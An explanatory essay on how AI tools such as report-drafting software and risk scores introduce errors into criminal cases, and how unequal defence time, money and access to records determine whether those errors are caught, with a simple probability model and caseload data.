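# AI errors in criminal justice and the unequal means of checking them

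## The stages of a criminal case and the points where AI is used

Police, prosecutors and courts now use artificial intelligence (AI) in ordinary criminal cases. Police officers use it to draft reports and to search photographs and video for suspects. Prosecutors use it for legal research and drafting. Many American judges look at a risk score before deciding whether to jail someone awaiting trial. The score is a statistical estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

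These systems and the people they assist all make mistakes. Criminal procedure has long-established ways of catching mistakes, but these depend on someone having the means of checking, which are the time, money, expertise and access to records needed to find an error. The state usually has more of these means than the accused, and it acts first. An officer can arrest someone because of a mistaken document, and a judge can order detention because of it, before the accused has seen the recording it was made from. A material error is a mistake that could change one of these decisions or a later charge, plea or sentence. How soon anyone can find one depends a good deal on the stage of the case.

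### From the stop to the bail hearing

In an imaginary case from an American city, an officer pulls over a car at night for a broken tail light, sees a bag of pills on the floor by the passenger's feet and asks whose it is. The driver says something, a truck goes past, and the officer's body camera records both. The officer arrests the driver for possession.

The officer could stop the car on reasonable suspicion alone, meaning specific facts that point to an offence. An arrest requires probable cause, which is enough factual basis for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. The US Supreme Court has declined to define this standard as a percentage. Probable cause requires far less proof than a conviction and can rest on second-hand information.

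The officer writes the report back at the station. The Federation of American Scientists says in *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* that such reports are generally the only written record of significant encounters between police and individuals, and that officers who testify months or years later typically rely on them for the details. At this point the officer, and perhaps a supervisor, has had a chance to check the text, but the driver has not seen it.

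If the driver stays in custody after an arrest without a warrant, a judge must rule promptly on probable cause. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this generally means within 48 hours. The judge can rule without the driver or a lawyer present, based on the officer's sworn written statement, which is often taken from the police report. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told Murphy and O'Brien for *Cops are using AI to write reports* (2024) that the police report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially in cases involving misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime.

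The bail hearing comes at about the same time, often at the driver's first appearance in court. The judge chooses between release, with or without conditions, and pretrial detention, which is jail before any finding of guilt. The judge has the officer's statement, the driver's criminal record and, in many counties, a risk score that court or pretrial-services staff calculate from that record and a few other facts. Only some counties provide a defence lawyer at this hearing. The lawyer can challenge a wrong entry in the record if the driver spots it, but will rarely have the camera footage yet.

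### From the charge to the appeal

A prosecutor then decides on the charge. For a misdemeanour, the prosecutor may file a short accusation based on little more than the police report. A felony, which is more serious, usually also requires a finding of probable cause, either by a grand jury that hears only the prosecutor's side or by a judge at a preliminary hearing. The prosecutor can ask for the footage at any time, and so is normally the first lawyer in the case with a real chance to check the police report against it.

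Prosecutors also have a duty of fairness that other lawyers do not. In *Berger v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court described the government's interest in a prosecution as "not that it shall win a case, but that justice shall be done". State rules of professional conduct forbid prosecutors to pursue charges they know lack probable cause, and require them to tell the defence about evidence that tends to clear the accused.

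The state's duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused on guilt or punishment is also constitutional. It comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the prosecution had withheld a statement in which Brady's companion admitted the killing for which both men were sentenced to death. Under *Brady* and later cases, the duty includes evidence that only the police hold and evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. A court will overturn a conviction for a breach only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. Separate state and federal rules, which Americans call discovery, cover much of the remaining file, such as the driver's own recorded words. Their timetables vary widely.

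*Brady* offers limited protection against AI errors because prosecutors cannot disclose a mistake that nobody on the state's side has noticed. Some disclosures may also come too late to inform a guilty plea, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over material for discrediting witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty.

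That matters because most convictions come from guilty pleas, many of them plea bargains, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lesser charge or sentence. The judge checks that the plea is voluntary and has some factual basis, which a prosecutor's summary of the police report can supply. If the driver takes the offer, the recording may well never be played.

At trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the driver does not have to prove anything. Under the hearsay rules, prosecutors generally cannot put the report before the jury as proof of what happened. The officer testifies in person instead, probably after rereading the report, and the defence lawyer can cross-examine the officer using the footage. This check is more thorough than any at an earlier stage, but it comes months after the arrest and few defendants go to trial.

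After a conviction, the judge passes sentence, often immediately if the offence is minor. In more serious cases, a probation officer first writes a presentence report on the offence and the offender. The report may include another risk score. Federal defendants receive the report at least 35 days before sentencing and have 14 days to object to it.

Appeals are poorly suited to correcting mistakes of fact. Appeal judges work from the lower court's record and do not normally hear new evidence, and a defendant who pleaded guilty has given up most grounds of appeal. Even if the judges find a mistake, they can uphold the conviction by ruling it a harmless error, meaning one that did not affect the outcome.

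### England and Wales

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) describes how a case runs in England and Wales. Police can charge less serious offences themselves, and the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge the rest. Its prosecutors must first find enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, a higher standard than probable cause, and then decide whether the public interest requires a prosecution. Police may generally hold a suspect for 24 hours without charge (longer for more serious offences, and up to 96 hours with a court's approval), and the suspect can get free legal advice at the station during that time.

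All adult cases begin in a magistrates' court, and over 90% also end there, without a jury, as Calder and colleagues note. The same magistrates or district judge rules on what evidence to admit and then on guilt. If they exclude a statement, they must disregard it, but having read it could still influence them.

English disclosure law, as written, is broader than *Brady*. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defence, whether or not it would have changed the verdict. Risk assessments are used mainly after conviction, when probation staff prepare one for the pre-sentence report. Prison staff may later use the same assessment to choose a prisoner's security category, so an error in it can affect both the sentence and the security category.

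### Where AI enters the case

Police can use AI as early as the stop. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* covers tools for identification and evidence analysis. These include licence-plate readers, software that sorts through video, jail calls and social media records, and face recognition, which compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns possible matches. An alert from a plate reader could have led police to stop the driver's car.

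The next stage is the police report. Report-drafting tools turn body-camera audio or dictation into a draft using a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officers using AI for reports may type in the facts, answer spoken questions or upload the recording, then edit and sign the draft. Calder and colleagues report that Hertfordshire police in England have tried a similar tool for witness statements.

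Legal drafting begins around the time of the charge. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a study of how AI might influence prosecutors, cites products advertised as producing a first draft of potential charges. It also cites prosecutors' offices that already report using AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence. Lawyers can use similar software to write the motions and briefs in which they argue points of law to a judge.

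Courts use risk scores at bail hearings and, in some places, at sentencing. The scores usually come from a formula based on statistics from past defendants' records, which need not involve a language model.

### Invented content and wrong predictions

If the drafting tool writes that the driver admitted the bag was his, when he said no such thing, it has produced invented content, commonly called hallucination. This is a statement, quotation or citation that an AI system produces without any basis in its source. The driver either made the admission or did not, so a person with the recording can often check it in minutes. Similarly, if a language model makes up a court decision for a legal brief, a lawyer can search for the decision and fail to find it. Both checks require access to the source and a reason to look.

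Now suppose the risk score places the driver in a group of whom 30 in 100 miss a court date, and the judge detains him. No recording can show whether the score was wrong about him. Because he is in jail, nobody will learn whether he would have come to court. Even if the judge had released him and he had come to every hearing, that would not have proved the score wrong, because it describes many people with similar records, 70 in 100 of whom do the same.

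The defendant's lawyer can check the facts that went into the score for errors, such as a conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. Checking the formula itself requires the outcomes of a large number of past defendants, someone who can analyse them, and the cooperation of whoever holds the data. Even a well-made formula will give high scores to some people who would have come back to court.

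Face recognition software returns a statistical measure of similarity, but the suspect either is or is not the man in the photograph, and a good alibi can show that he is not.

### How many police forces and prosecutors use AI

Nobody has a full count of how often AI is used, and the largest figures for report drafting come from Axon, which sells the drafting tool Draft One. The digital-rights group EFF identifies Draft One as the most popular tool of its kind. Axon is also the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Axon (2025) reported that Draft One had been used for over 100,000 reports by April 2025. *AI Writes the Police Report*, by the blogger rawveg, cites a later company count of roughly 600 departments and 600,000 reports.

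If that is right, about 3% of the country's more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies use Draft One. The share of officers with access is probably higher, because most agencies are tiny and the known users include big-city departments. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* gives a similar figure, more than 500 agencies, but for Axon Assistant, a different product that also translates conversations and answers policy questions. Another vendor, Mark43, told Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features.

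Police departments may not be able to count how many of their reports contain AI-generated language. According to EFF, when a Politico reporter asked seven agencies in September 2024, administrators had no technical way to identify them.

Departments also differ in which cases they allow the tool to be used for. Murphy and O'Brien found that in 2024 Oklahoma City limited the tool to minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, let officers use it for anything. San Francisco was piloting it for citations and lower-level cases in January 2026, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). Departments presumably choose minor cases because they look safe, but these are the cases in which a judge is most likely to see only the report.

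Surveys of police use of AI in general are not much more reliable. In PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety* (2026), 22.8% of 1,975 respondents had used AI to support operations, but the respondents included firefighters and prison staff. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) reports that 83% of agencies at a roundtable had formally deployed an AI tool. Only 13 agencies took part, by invitation, and Microsoft hosted and helped to fund the event. No whole number out of 13 comes to 83%, so the institute may have counted individual participants. At the federal level, FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports 188 active uses in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, which the department calls incomplete.

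There is no reliable national figure for how many prosecutors use AI. In November 2025, the Texas prosecutors' association was still asking its members to fill in a first survey (TDCAA, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) survey*, 2025). *Integrating AI (2025)*, a guide for prosecutors' offices, advises managers to find out which tools their staff already use. The head of Tennessee's prosecutors' conference told legislators that district attorneys' offices around the state were using AI for legal research and trial preparation and were short of roughly 75 assistant prosecutors (Hoodline, *Swamped Tennessee prosecutors quietly turn to AI as cases pile up*, 2026).

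The closest available figure comes from a survey of lawyers of every kind. *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) found that 62% of those surveyed used AI, up from 30% two years earlier.

Judges' use of AI is better documented. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered a random-sample survey in late 2025 had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

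In England and Wales, many of the police uses of AI that Calder and colleagues list are still at the trial or proof-of-concept stage, but that may change soon. The National Policing Institute reports that in June 2026 the United Kingdom opened PoliceAI, a centre with £75 million over three years to develop, test and spread AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales.

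## How unequal means of checking change the harm from an error

Suppose the driver's police report contains the false admission that the pills were his. The officer may notice it before signing. If not, the driver's lawyer may find it by playing the recording, or the judge may ask a question that brings it out. The admission stays in the case only if all three miss it. Even if one of them finds it, the driver may already have spent weeks in jail.

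### A model with three checks

A short formula can express this. Let *N* be the number of documents that police and prosecutors file, and assume that each contains at most one material error. Then define four probabilities:

- *e* is the chance that a document contains a material error when it reaches the person who will sign it.
- *s* is the chance that the signer misses the error.
- *d* is the chance that the defence misses an error that the signer has missed.
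- *c* is the chance that the court misses an error that both of them have missed.

The expected number of errors that nobody catches is *N* × *e* × *s* × *d* × *c*.

The multiplication is valid because *d* and *c* refer only to errors that got past the earlier checks. Those errors will often be harder to notice. A lawyer who would notice most of the mistakes in a raw draft may notice a much smaller share of those left after the officer has removed the obvious ones.

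Every number in this example is an assumption. Police and prosecutors file 1,000 documents, and 50 of them contain a material error. The people who sign the documents catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. A defence with time to check catches 70% of those 20 and leaves 6, while a defence without time catches 10% and leaves 18. Courts catch none of the remaining errors.

Defendants whose lawyers lack time therefore face three times as many uncaught errors. That ratio would hold for any error rate in the drafts and any share of errors caught by signers, as long as both were the same for the two groups of defendants. Better work by the state can make up for a weak defence, but the improvement has to be large. Halving the errors in the drafts would bring the 18 down to 9. To bring it down to 6, signers would have to catch about 87% of errors instead of 60%.

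Guilty pleas reduce the value of a good defence. Suppose that half of the defendants plead guilty before their lawyers have checked anything, and that errors are equally common in their cases. Ten of the 20 errors then get no defence check. The defence with time catches 7 of the other 10, which leaves 13 uncaught, and the defence without time catches 1, which leaves 19. Having time therefore reduces the number of uncaught errors by 6, compared with 12 without the early pleas.

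A count of uncaught errors also leaves out the harm that an error does before someone finds it. This example ignores the guilty pleas and assumes that each of the 20 defendants is in jail only because of the error and will stay there for 90 days unless someone corrects it. If the defence with time finds its 14 errors on day 10, its 20 clients spend a total of 680 days in jail. If the defence without time finds its 2 errors on day 60, its 20 clients spend a total of 1,740 days in jail. Speed accounts for much of the difference. If the defence with time also took until day 60 to find its 14 errors, its clients would spend 1,380 days in jail.

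The example so far treats the 20 errors as unrelated, but they could all come from one flaw in one tool, such as speech recognition that misses the word "not" in traffic noise. If 20 lawyers work separately and each has only a 10% chance of noticing the flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. That discovery could then correct all 20 cases, but only if someone tells the other 19 defendants. If every lawyer misses the flaw for the same reason, for instance because the manufacturer will not let anyone test the software, having 20 lawyers is no better than having one.

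### What the model cannot establish

Because the inputs are invented, the model cannot show how often AI errors occur, how many people they harm, or whether AI-assisted documents are worse than the ones they replace. It also cannot show that any defendant was innocent or that any decision would have been different without the error.

The model fits a false admission better than a risk score, because nobody can detect that a prediction about one person is wrong. Errors that help the defendant also need separate treatment, because a defence lawyer who finds one generally has no duty to point it out. The model also treats each probability as fixed, but people may check more or less carefully depending on who else is checking.

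### Where the inequality comes from

The assumed gap between 70% and 10% could have several causes, because lawyers need different things to find different errors. Finding an invented court decision requires only a little time, while finding the false admission also requires the recording. Finding a fault in DNA software may require the program, suitable test data, an expert and the money to pay the expert, and a defence that lacks just one of these may find nothing.

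The first difficulty is often access, starting with the original draft in the case of AI-assisted police reports. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes an Axon executive telling prosecutors that the company does not store the original draft of a Draft One report "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. California has since required agencies to keep the first draft. If the draft was not kept, a lawyer who finds the false admission cannot tell whether the software or the officer put it there, and so has little basis for asking whether the same thing has happened in other cases.

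Companies that sell forensic software and risk scores often refuse to show the defence how their products work, because they regard this as a trade secret. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that criminal courts should not accept this as a reason to withhold evidence. In Pennsylvania, a defendant facing the death penalty could not get the source code for the software behind the critical evidence against him. In Wisconsin, the state supreme court refused to let a defendant examine the formula behind a risk score used at his sentencing, in part because the judge had not seen it either. This treated the defendant and the judge equally, but neither of them could check the formula.

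The rules of evidence in at least 21 states include a trade secret privilege, which is a right to withhold trade secrets. Wexler opposes extending it from civil to criminal cases. Courts already issue protective orders for other sensitive material, such as witnesses' medical records, that limit who may see it and how they may use it. She wants courts to do the same for trade secrets and go no further. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* notes that developers worry about theft and lost revenue. But some developers have refused even subpoenas that offered a protective order, and those refusals are hard to justify unless defence lawyers are especially likely to break court orders.

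Even permission to look at the code may be of little use. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the company behind TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, at first offered to let the defence read the code on a read-only iPad and take notes with pen and paper. A group of skilled lawyers from around the country eventually negotiated better terms, but most defendants don't have such a group to help them.

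The defence can also lack access to data unrelated to how a tool works. *Privacy Asymmetries* (Wexler, 2021) describes a man whom New York police jailed for breaking a family court protective order. His accuser had given the police screenshots of harassing messages and a threatening voicemail, and neither the police nor the prosecutor questioned this evidence. His lawyer subpoenaed SpoofCard, a company that lets customers send messages that seem to come from someone else's number. Its records showed that the accuser had sent the messages to herself and had used a voice changer for the voicemail. The prosecutor dropped the charges and the man went free.

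No AI error was involved, but the case shows how much has to go right. The man was in custody and, as Wexler points out, might well have pleaded guilty. *Brady* would not have helped him, because the records belonged to a private company and the state did not have them. His lawyer was a specialist who supervised the digital forensics unit at New York's Legal Aid Society.

Several privacy statutes would have blocked such a subpoena if another kind of company had held the records. They expressly allow police and prosecutors to obtain the data but do not mention the defence, and courts have repeatedly interpreted that omission as a ban. Wexler argues that this is worse than ordinary unfairness because defence lawyers are the only people in the American system whose job is to look for evidence of innocence. A rule that stops only them from searching therefore keeps evidence of innocence in particular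 out of court. She thinks legislators mostly did this by accident, and proposes a standard clause that would give both sides the same access.

Police also keep some of their own methods secret, and courts often let them under the law enforcement privilege. Wexler (2025), in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, found that more than 1,100 federal opinions had cited this privilege over forty years. For over a decade, police used it to hide Stingrays, devices that trick nearby phones into revealing information. When some judges ordered disclosure, prosecutors dropped the case. Wexler accepts that a few methods would stop working if everyone knew about them. She proposes that judges ask how carefully the police guarded the information before the dispute, and order disclosure if a protective order would guard it just as well.

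Dropping the case is a good result for that defendant, but nobody else learns about the flaw. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of how public defenders challenge forensic software, describes a similar problem. Public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, said that prosecutors could end a challenge by withdrawing the software's output or offering a plea deal. In the example with one flaw and 20 cases, either move could keep the discovery from reaching the other 19.

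Better access does little to help a lawyer who has no time to use it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites public defenders in Louisiana with as many as 1,000 clients. Police and prosecutors can also be short of time, but they can usually decide when to file, and the defence then has to respond.

Most defence offices have to hire their experts, so their access to expertise depends on money. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to a state-funded psychiatric expert in some cases, but Abebe and colleagues write that it remains unclear how far this right extends to other experts. The people who know a program best usually work for its manufacturer, which sells mainly to police and prosecutors. They sometimes testify for the prosecution and are unlikely to volunteer the program's weaknesses to the defence. The state may also know little about how well a program works. Fair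 and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a briefing for district attorneys, warns that report-drafting products have had no independent evaluation.

Custody makes every other shortage worse. Suppose the driver's lawyer needs three weeks to get the body-camera footage, and the prosecutor offers a plea bargain. If the driver is at home, he can wait for the footage with little hardship. If he is in jail, waiting means three more weeks there and perhaps losing his job. He might reasonably take a deal that lets him go home today, even though he knows the report is wrong.

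### When the report is the only record

The driver's choice is close to the centre of Ferguson's argument about AI-assisted reports. In minor cases, prosecutors and judges often have little besides the report. Because more than 95% of cases end in plea bargains, Ferguson concludes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that there may never be a chance to check the report's accuracy. In the model, *d* would be close to 1 for most defendants, however good their lawyers are.

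Ferguson also expects errors that are hard to notice, for reasons that Mary Fan, another law professor, sets out in a Jotwell review of his work. A language model fills gaps with what usually comes next, and its choice of words can blur the order of events, which can decide whether a search was lawful. If the report on the driver says that the officer saw the pills and then opened the door, the search looks proper, but if the officer actually opened the door first, the search may have been unlawful. A judge who reads only the report can't tell that the software supplied the usual sequence. An AI-assisted report could therefore hide a lack of probable cause even if it contains no invented quotations.

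Ferguson also thinks the prospect of writing a tedious report discourages officers from making some discretionary arrests. If software removes the tedium, officers may make more of these arrests. The number of cases, *N*, would then rise, and so would the number of uncaught errors, even if the share of reports with errors stayed the same. This is a plausible prediction about how officers will behave, but it would need arrest data to support it.

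Stanley adds that AI drafting can make the checks less independent. A recording and an officer's memory are separate pieces of evidence. The AI draft summarizes the recording's audio, and an officer who reads it before writing anything down may start to remember events as the draft describes them. If the officer later testifies that the driver admitted the pills were his, the testimony will seem to confirm the report, even though both may come from the same mistake.

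### Testing a machine that cannot be cross-examined

The defense can at least question the officer at trial, but it cannot question software. *Machine Testimony*, by the law professor Andrea Roth, starts from this problem in examining how courts treat information from machines. It opens with a man convicted of illegally re-entering the United States, who insisted that he had been arrested in Mexico. An officer testified to entering GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the marker would have been classic hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because a program had placed it automatically.

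Roth argues that such output is a claim about the world, and that jurors need some way of judging whether to believe it. A program's design may lead it to produce false statements, its output may be ambiguous, and it may analyse the facts wrongly, even though it does not forget or tell self-serving lies. If a human expert merely reads out the result in court, questioning that expert provides only what Roth calls a "veneer of scrutiny".

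She thinks the shift towards machine evidence has made fact-finding more accurate on the whole, and she does not want courts to exclude such evidence in general. Most of her remedies apply before trial. She would let the defence run the program itself with different assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. The defence would also receive the results of earlier runs, so that the prosecution cannot try several settings and show the jury only the most damaging result.

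A defence that finds a fault may still fail to have the evidence excluded. Roth describes an expert who reviewed the code of a breath-alcohol machine used in New Jersey and documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect the reading. A court declined to exclude the results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that any reading had been wrong. The state supreme court did order changes to the software for future use. In the model's terms, a court can therefore miss an error that the defence has found.

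That expert had no way to show how a tool performs in cases like the defendant's, and Abebe and colleagues try to supply one. Reading code can reveal programming mistakes, but it cannot give an error rate. Published validation studies give error rates, but only for the samples the researchers chose, and the researchers may not be neutral. One government review listed eight studies of TrueAllele, and the chief executive of the program's manufacturer co-wrote seven of them. Even an unbiased error rate can mislead because it is an average. A hypothetical DNA tool that is right for 99% of mixtures and always wrong for the other 1% would have a low overall error rate, but it would be useless to a defendant whose sample falls in the 1%.

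One proposal is to let the defence design a test of the tool. Let *A* be the tool and *Q* a distribution of test inputs, in practice a set of samples whose correct answers are known. The function check(*A*, *Q*) returns Pass if the tool performs acceptably on *Q*, and Fail otherwise. The defence chooses a family *F* of such distributions, each resembling the case in some relevant way. The tool passes the whole test only if check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*.

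If the crime-scene sample contains between 100 and 200 picograms of DNA from two people, one test set might consist of two-person mixtures with that amount of DNA. Another might consist of two-person mixtures in which one person contributed two to four times as much as the other. The tool has to do well on each set separately. The defence also proposes the measure of performance and the pass mark.

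Abebe and colleagues admit that this leaves much unsettled. A defence could pick only inputs on which the tool is known to fail, and the framework has no rule for who decides when the prosecution objects. Data may also be scarce. They count the tool as failing on any set of inputs too small to give a confident answer, which puts the burden on the side that wants to use the tool. But a narrow enough set will always be too small, so a defence could in principle make any tool fail by choosing one.

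Their practical proposals seem more likely to help an ordinary defendant. Scientists could write standard affidavits about the known weaknesses of each tool and build ready-made tests that lawyers run with the details of their own cases. STRmix, another DNA program, had been used in over 220,000 cases by 2020, according to its maker, and one good test could serve the defence in many of them. In this one respect, errors from a shared tool are easier to deal with than the separate mistakes of thousands of officers.

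### Objections to the theory

The burden of proof exists partly to make up for the state's advantages, and a lawyer with no time to investigate can still insist that the prosecution prove its case. This protects defendants, but only the few who go to trial. Even at trial, an error that nobody has noticed gives jurors no reason to doubt the evidence. The public defenders in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* often found judges and jurors uncritical of the technology. The burden of proof therefore protects defendants better against weak evidence than against wrong evidence that looks strong.

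The objection that people also make mistakes without AI is largely right. Fan notes in Jotwell that police reports were full of copied boilerplate long before Draft One, and Stanley, who opposes AI drafting, concedes that human memory is easily changed. The model applies to errors from any source, and a tool that halved the number of errors would help the clients of overstretched lawyers most, cutting their uncaught errors from 18 to 9 while those of other clients fell from 6 to 3. This does not establish that current tools reduce errors. In one study described by the ACLU of Oregon, experienced police managers rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate than ordinary ones, although rating a report is not the same as checking it against the recording.

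AI could also make checking easier for both groups. Defence lawyers can already buy tools that transcribe recordings and review evidence, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, though public defenders have to worry about what happens to confidential material such as medical records. Suppose such tools raised the share of errors caught from 10% to 40% for defence lawyers without time to check, and from 70% to 85% for those with time. Uncaught errors would fall from 18 to 12 in the first group and from 6 to 3 in the second. The difference between the groups would shrink from 12 errors to 9, even though the first group would go from having three times as many uncaught errors as the second to having four times as many.

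That would be a large improvement, but almost all of it would come from needing less time and somewhat less expertise. Software cannot transcribe footage that the police have not handed over, and it cannot get the driver out of jail while he waits. A defence tool may also transcribe the same words wrongly because of noise from the same passing truck.

Prosecutors also have their own reasons to check, because relying on a false report can lose them the case and embarrass them in public. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, learned that Draft One had wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. Resch reports in *Generative Suspicion* that the office stopped accepting any AI-assisted narratives, and that its chief deputy warned the consequences would be "devastating" if an officer testified to such an error. The incentive does not always work, since prosecutors in Nevada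 County, California, have filed briefs with false citations that anyone could have looked up.

Where it does work, it should work best when signers face lawyers who are likely to find the error. Suppose that signers who expect a thorough defence catch 80% of errors instead of 60%. They leave 10 errors, and defence lawyers with time to check reduce these to 3. Signers who expect no serious check still catch 60%, and defence lawyers without time to check still leave 18 errors. Clients of the lawyers without time would then face six times as many uncaught errors as the other clients, instead of three times.

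## What caseload data and surveys show about the defence's means of checking

### How many convictions come from guilty pleas

In fiscal year 2025, 97.7% of the people sentenced in US federal courts had pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, which covers 66,662 cases. Immigration cases raise this figure slightly. Of the 25,119 immigration cases, 99.7% ended in a plea, while only about 75% of murder defendants pleaded guilty. Without the immigration cases, the overall share would still be about 96.5%.

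State courts handle most American criminal cases but keep much poorer records than federal courts. The usual figure is that 94% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas, based on a Justice Department survey of sentences imposed in 2006. The figure leaves out misdemeanours, and local practice varies. One lawyer in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that people charged with misdemeanours in Washington, D.C. have almost no reason to plead guilty, because the penalties are minor and a plea creates a lasting record.

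A plea rate also doesn't show what the lawyer had checked beforehand. Someone who pleads guilty after the lawyer has watched every recording counts the same as someone who pleads guilty at the first hearing. Some pleas do come too early. For *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing*, a study funded by the state legislature, Brink, Charles and colleagues (2025) spoke to a former client who had felt pressed to take a deal at the first court appearance, before the lawyer had investigated anything.

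### How much time a case needs

In 1973 a national commission set the maximum for a public defender at 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. For a lawyer working 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year, that allows about 14 hours for each felony or 5 for each misdemeanour. Critics objected that the commission had no rigorous method and gave a murder the same weight as a theft, but its limits remained the usual standard for decades.

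The National Public Defense Workload Study replaced them in 2023. Its researchers reviewed 17 earlier workload studies from 16 jurisdictions, surveyed defence lawyers across the country and then convened a panel of 33 experienced defence lawyers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They aimed to estimate how many hours a lawyer needs to represent a client properly, regardless of how many hours lawyers spend now. Dividing 2,080, the number of hours in a year of 40-hour weeks, by the hours needed for a type of case gives how many such cases one lawyer can take in a year.

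| Type of case | Hours per case | New cases per lawyer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
| Low-level misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |

The new standard allows about as much time for a minor misdemeanour as the old one allowed for the average felony. Brink and colleagues attribute the increase to changes in criminal practice, including the quantity of digital evidence.

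These hours are the judgement of defence lawyers, who have an obvious interest in smaller caseloads. The study did not test whether a lawyer who spends 14 hours on a misdemeanour finds more errors than one who spends 7. However, Brink and colleagues cite research in which moving a public defender from the 25th to the 75th percentile of caseload nearly doubled the average sentence. Longer sentences could come from weaker negotiation as well as from missed errors, so this research supports the general claim that time matters better than it supports any particular number of hours.

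### Actual caseloads

Reliable caseload figures are hard to find. California collects none, and when Brink and colleagues asked lawyers how many cases they had, several answered "no idea". Of those who knew, one had received about 2,000 misdemeanour cases in ten months, a rate of 2,400 a year, which is 16 times the standard for the least serious misdemeanours. Another had 454 misdemeanour cases open at once, when the standard implies between 40 and 80.

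Those are individual accounts and probably not typical, but evidence from whole offices also suggests that public defenders have too much work. About half of California's chief public defenders had applied the 2023 standards to their own offices. Nearly all of them found that they needed more trial lawyers, with one office needing 22% more and several others needing 100% more. In Los Angeles, the ACLU of Southern California calculated that public defenders' workloads required at least 4,160 hours a year, twice what a full-time lawyer works.

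Even if the panel's estimate of the hours a case needs were twice the true figure, many of these lawyers would still have too many cases. The limit for minor misdemeanours would rise from 150 to 300, and the lawyer with 2,400 would have eight times that many. But the office that needed 22% more lawyers would have enough.

### One caseload in minutes

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* cites public defenders in Utah who handle up to 525 misdemeanour cases a year, a heavy caseload but far from the worst. If a lawyer with that caseload spent an entire working year of 2,080 hours on casework, each case would get just under four hours.

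Suppose two officers attended the driver's traffic stop and each recorded 45 minutes of video. Watching both recordings takes 90 minutes. If the prosecution also files a brief that cites ten court decisions, it might take 10 minutes to confirm that they all exist and another 100 to read enough of each to see whether it supports the argument. That leaves 38 minutes for meeting the driver, negotiating with the prosecutor and every court appearance. Under the 2023 standard, the lawyer would have more than ten hours left. The lawyer with 2,400 cases has 52 minutes per client, enough to watch one of the two recordings and spend seven minutes on everything else.

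The assumption of 90 minutes of video is plausible. A Californian office told Brink and colleagues that it had received 620 hours of body-camera footage per lawyer in a year, which would take more than 15 weeks to watch. Spread over 525 cases, that would be 71 minutes each. Individual cases can differ greatly from this average. One lawyer in the Princeton interviews described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, perhaps 10 of which had nothing to do with the crime.

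In practice, lawyers save time by being selective. Many minor cases never involve a written brief, and a lawyer can check one quoted admission by going straight to that part of the recording. But the lawyer has to suspect the quotation first. Finding something the report left out, such as an officer opening the car door too early, can mean watching all the footage. Lawyers also take time from one client to give to another. Those in California described this as triage and said clients with minor charges usually lost out.

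### Staff and money on each side

In 2022, California's public defender offices had 73% as many lawyers and 37% as many investigators as the district attorneys' offices in their counties. The public defender offices had 0.77 support staff for each lawyer, while the district attorneys' offices had 1.82.

Prosecutors' additional work explains part of this difference. They also handle cases in which the accused has hired a private lawyer, and they review arrests that never lead to charges. Publicly funded lawyers represent between 80% and 90% of people accused of crimes, so public defence would need somewhat fewer lawyers than prosecution even if both sides had equal time for each case. Public defender offices also have to pass some clients to outside lawyers, who are not counted in the 73%, because of conflicts of interest. On the other hand, one prosecutor can pursue three people for the same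 robbery, while each of the three needs a separate defence lawyer.

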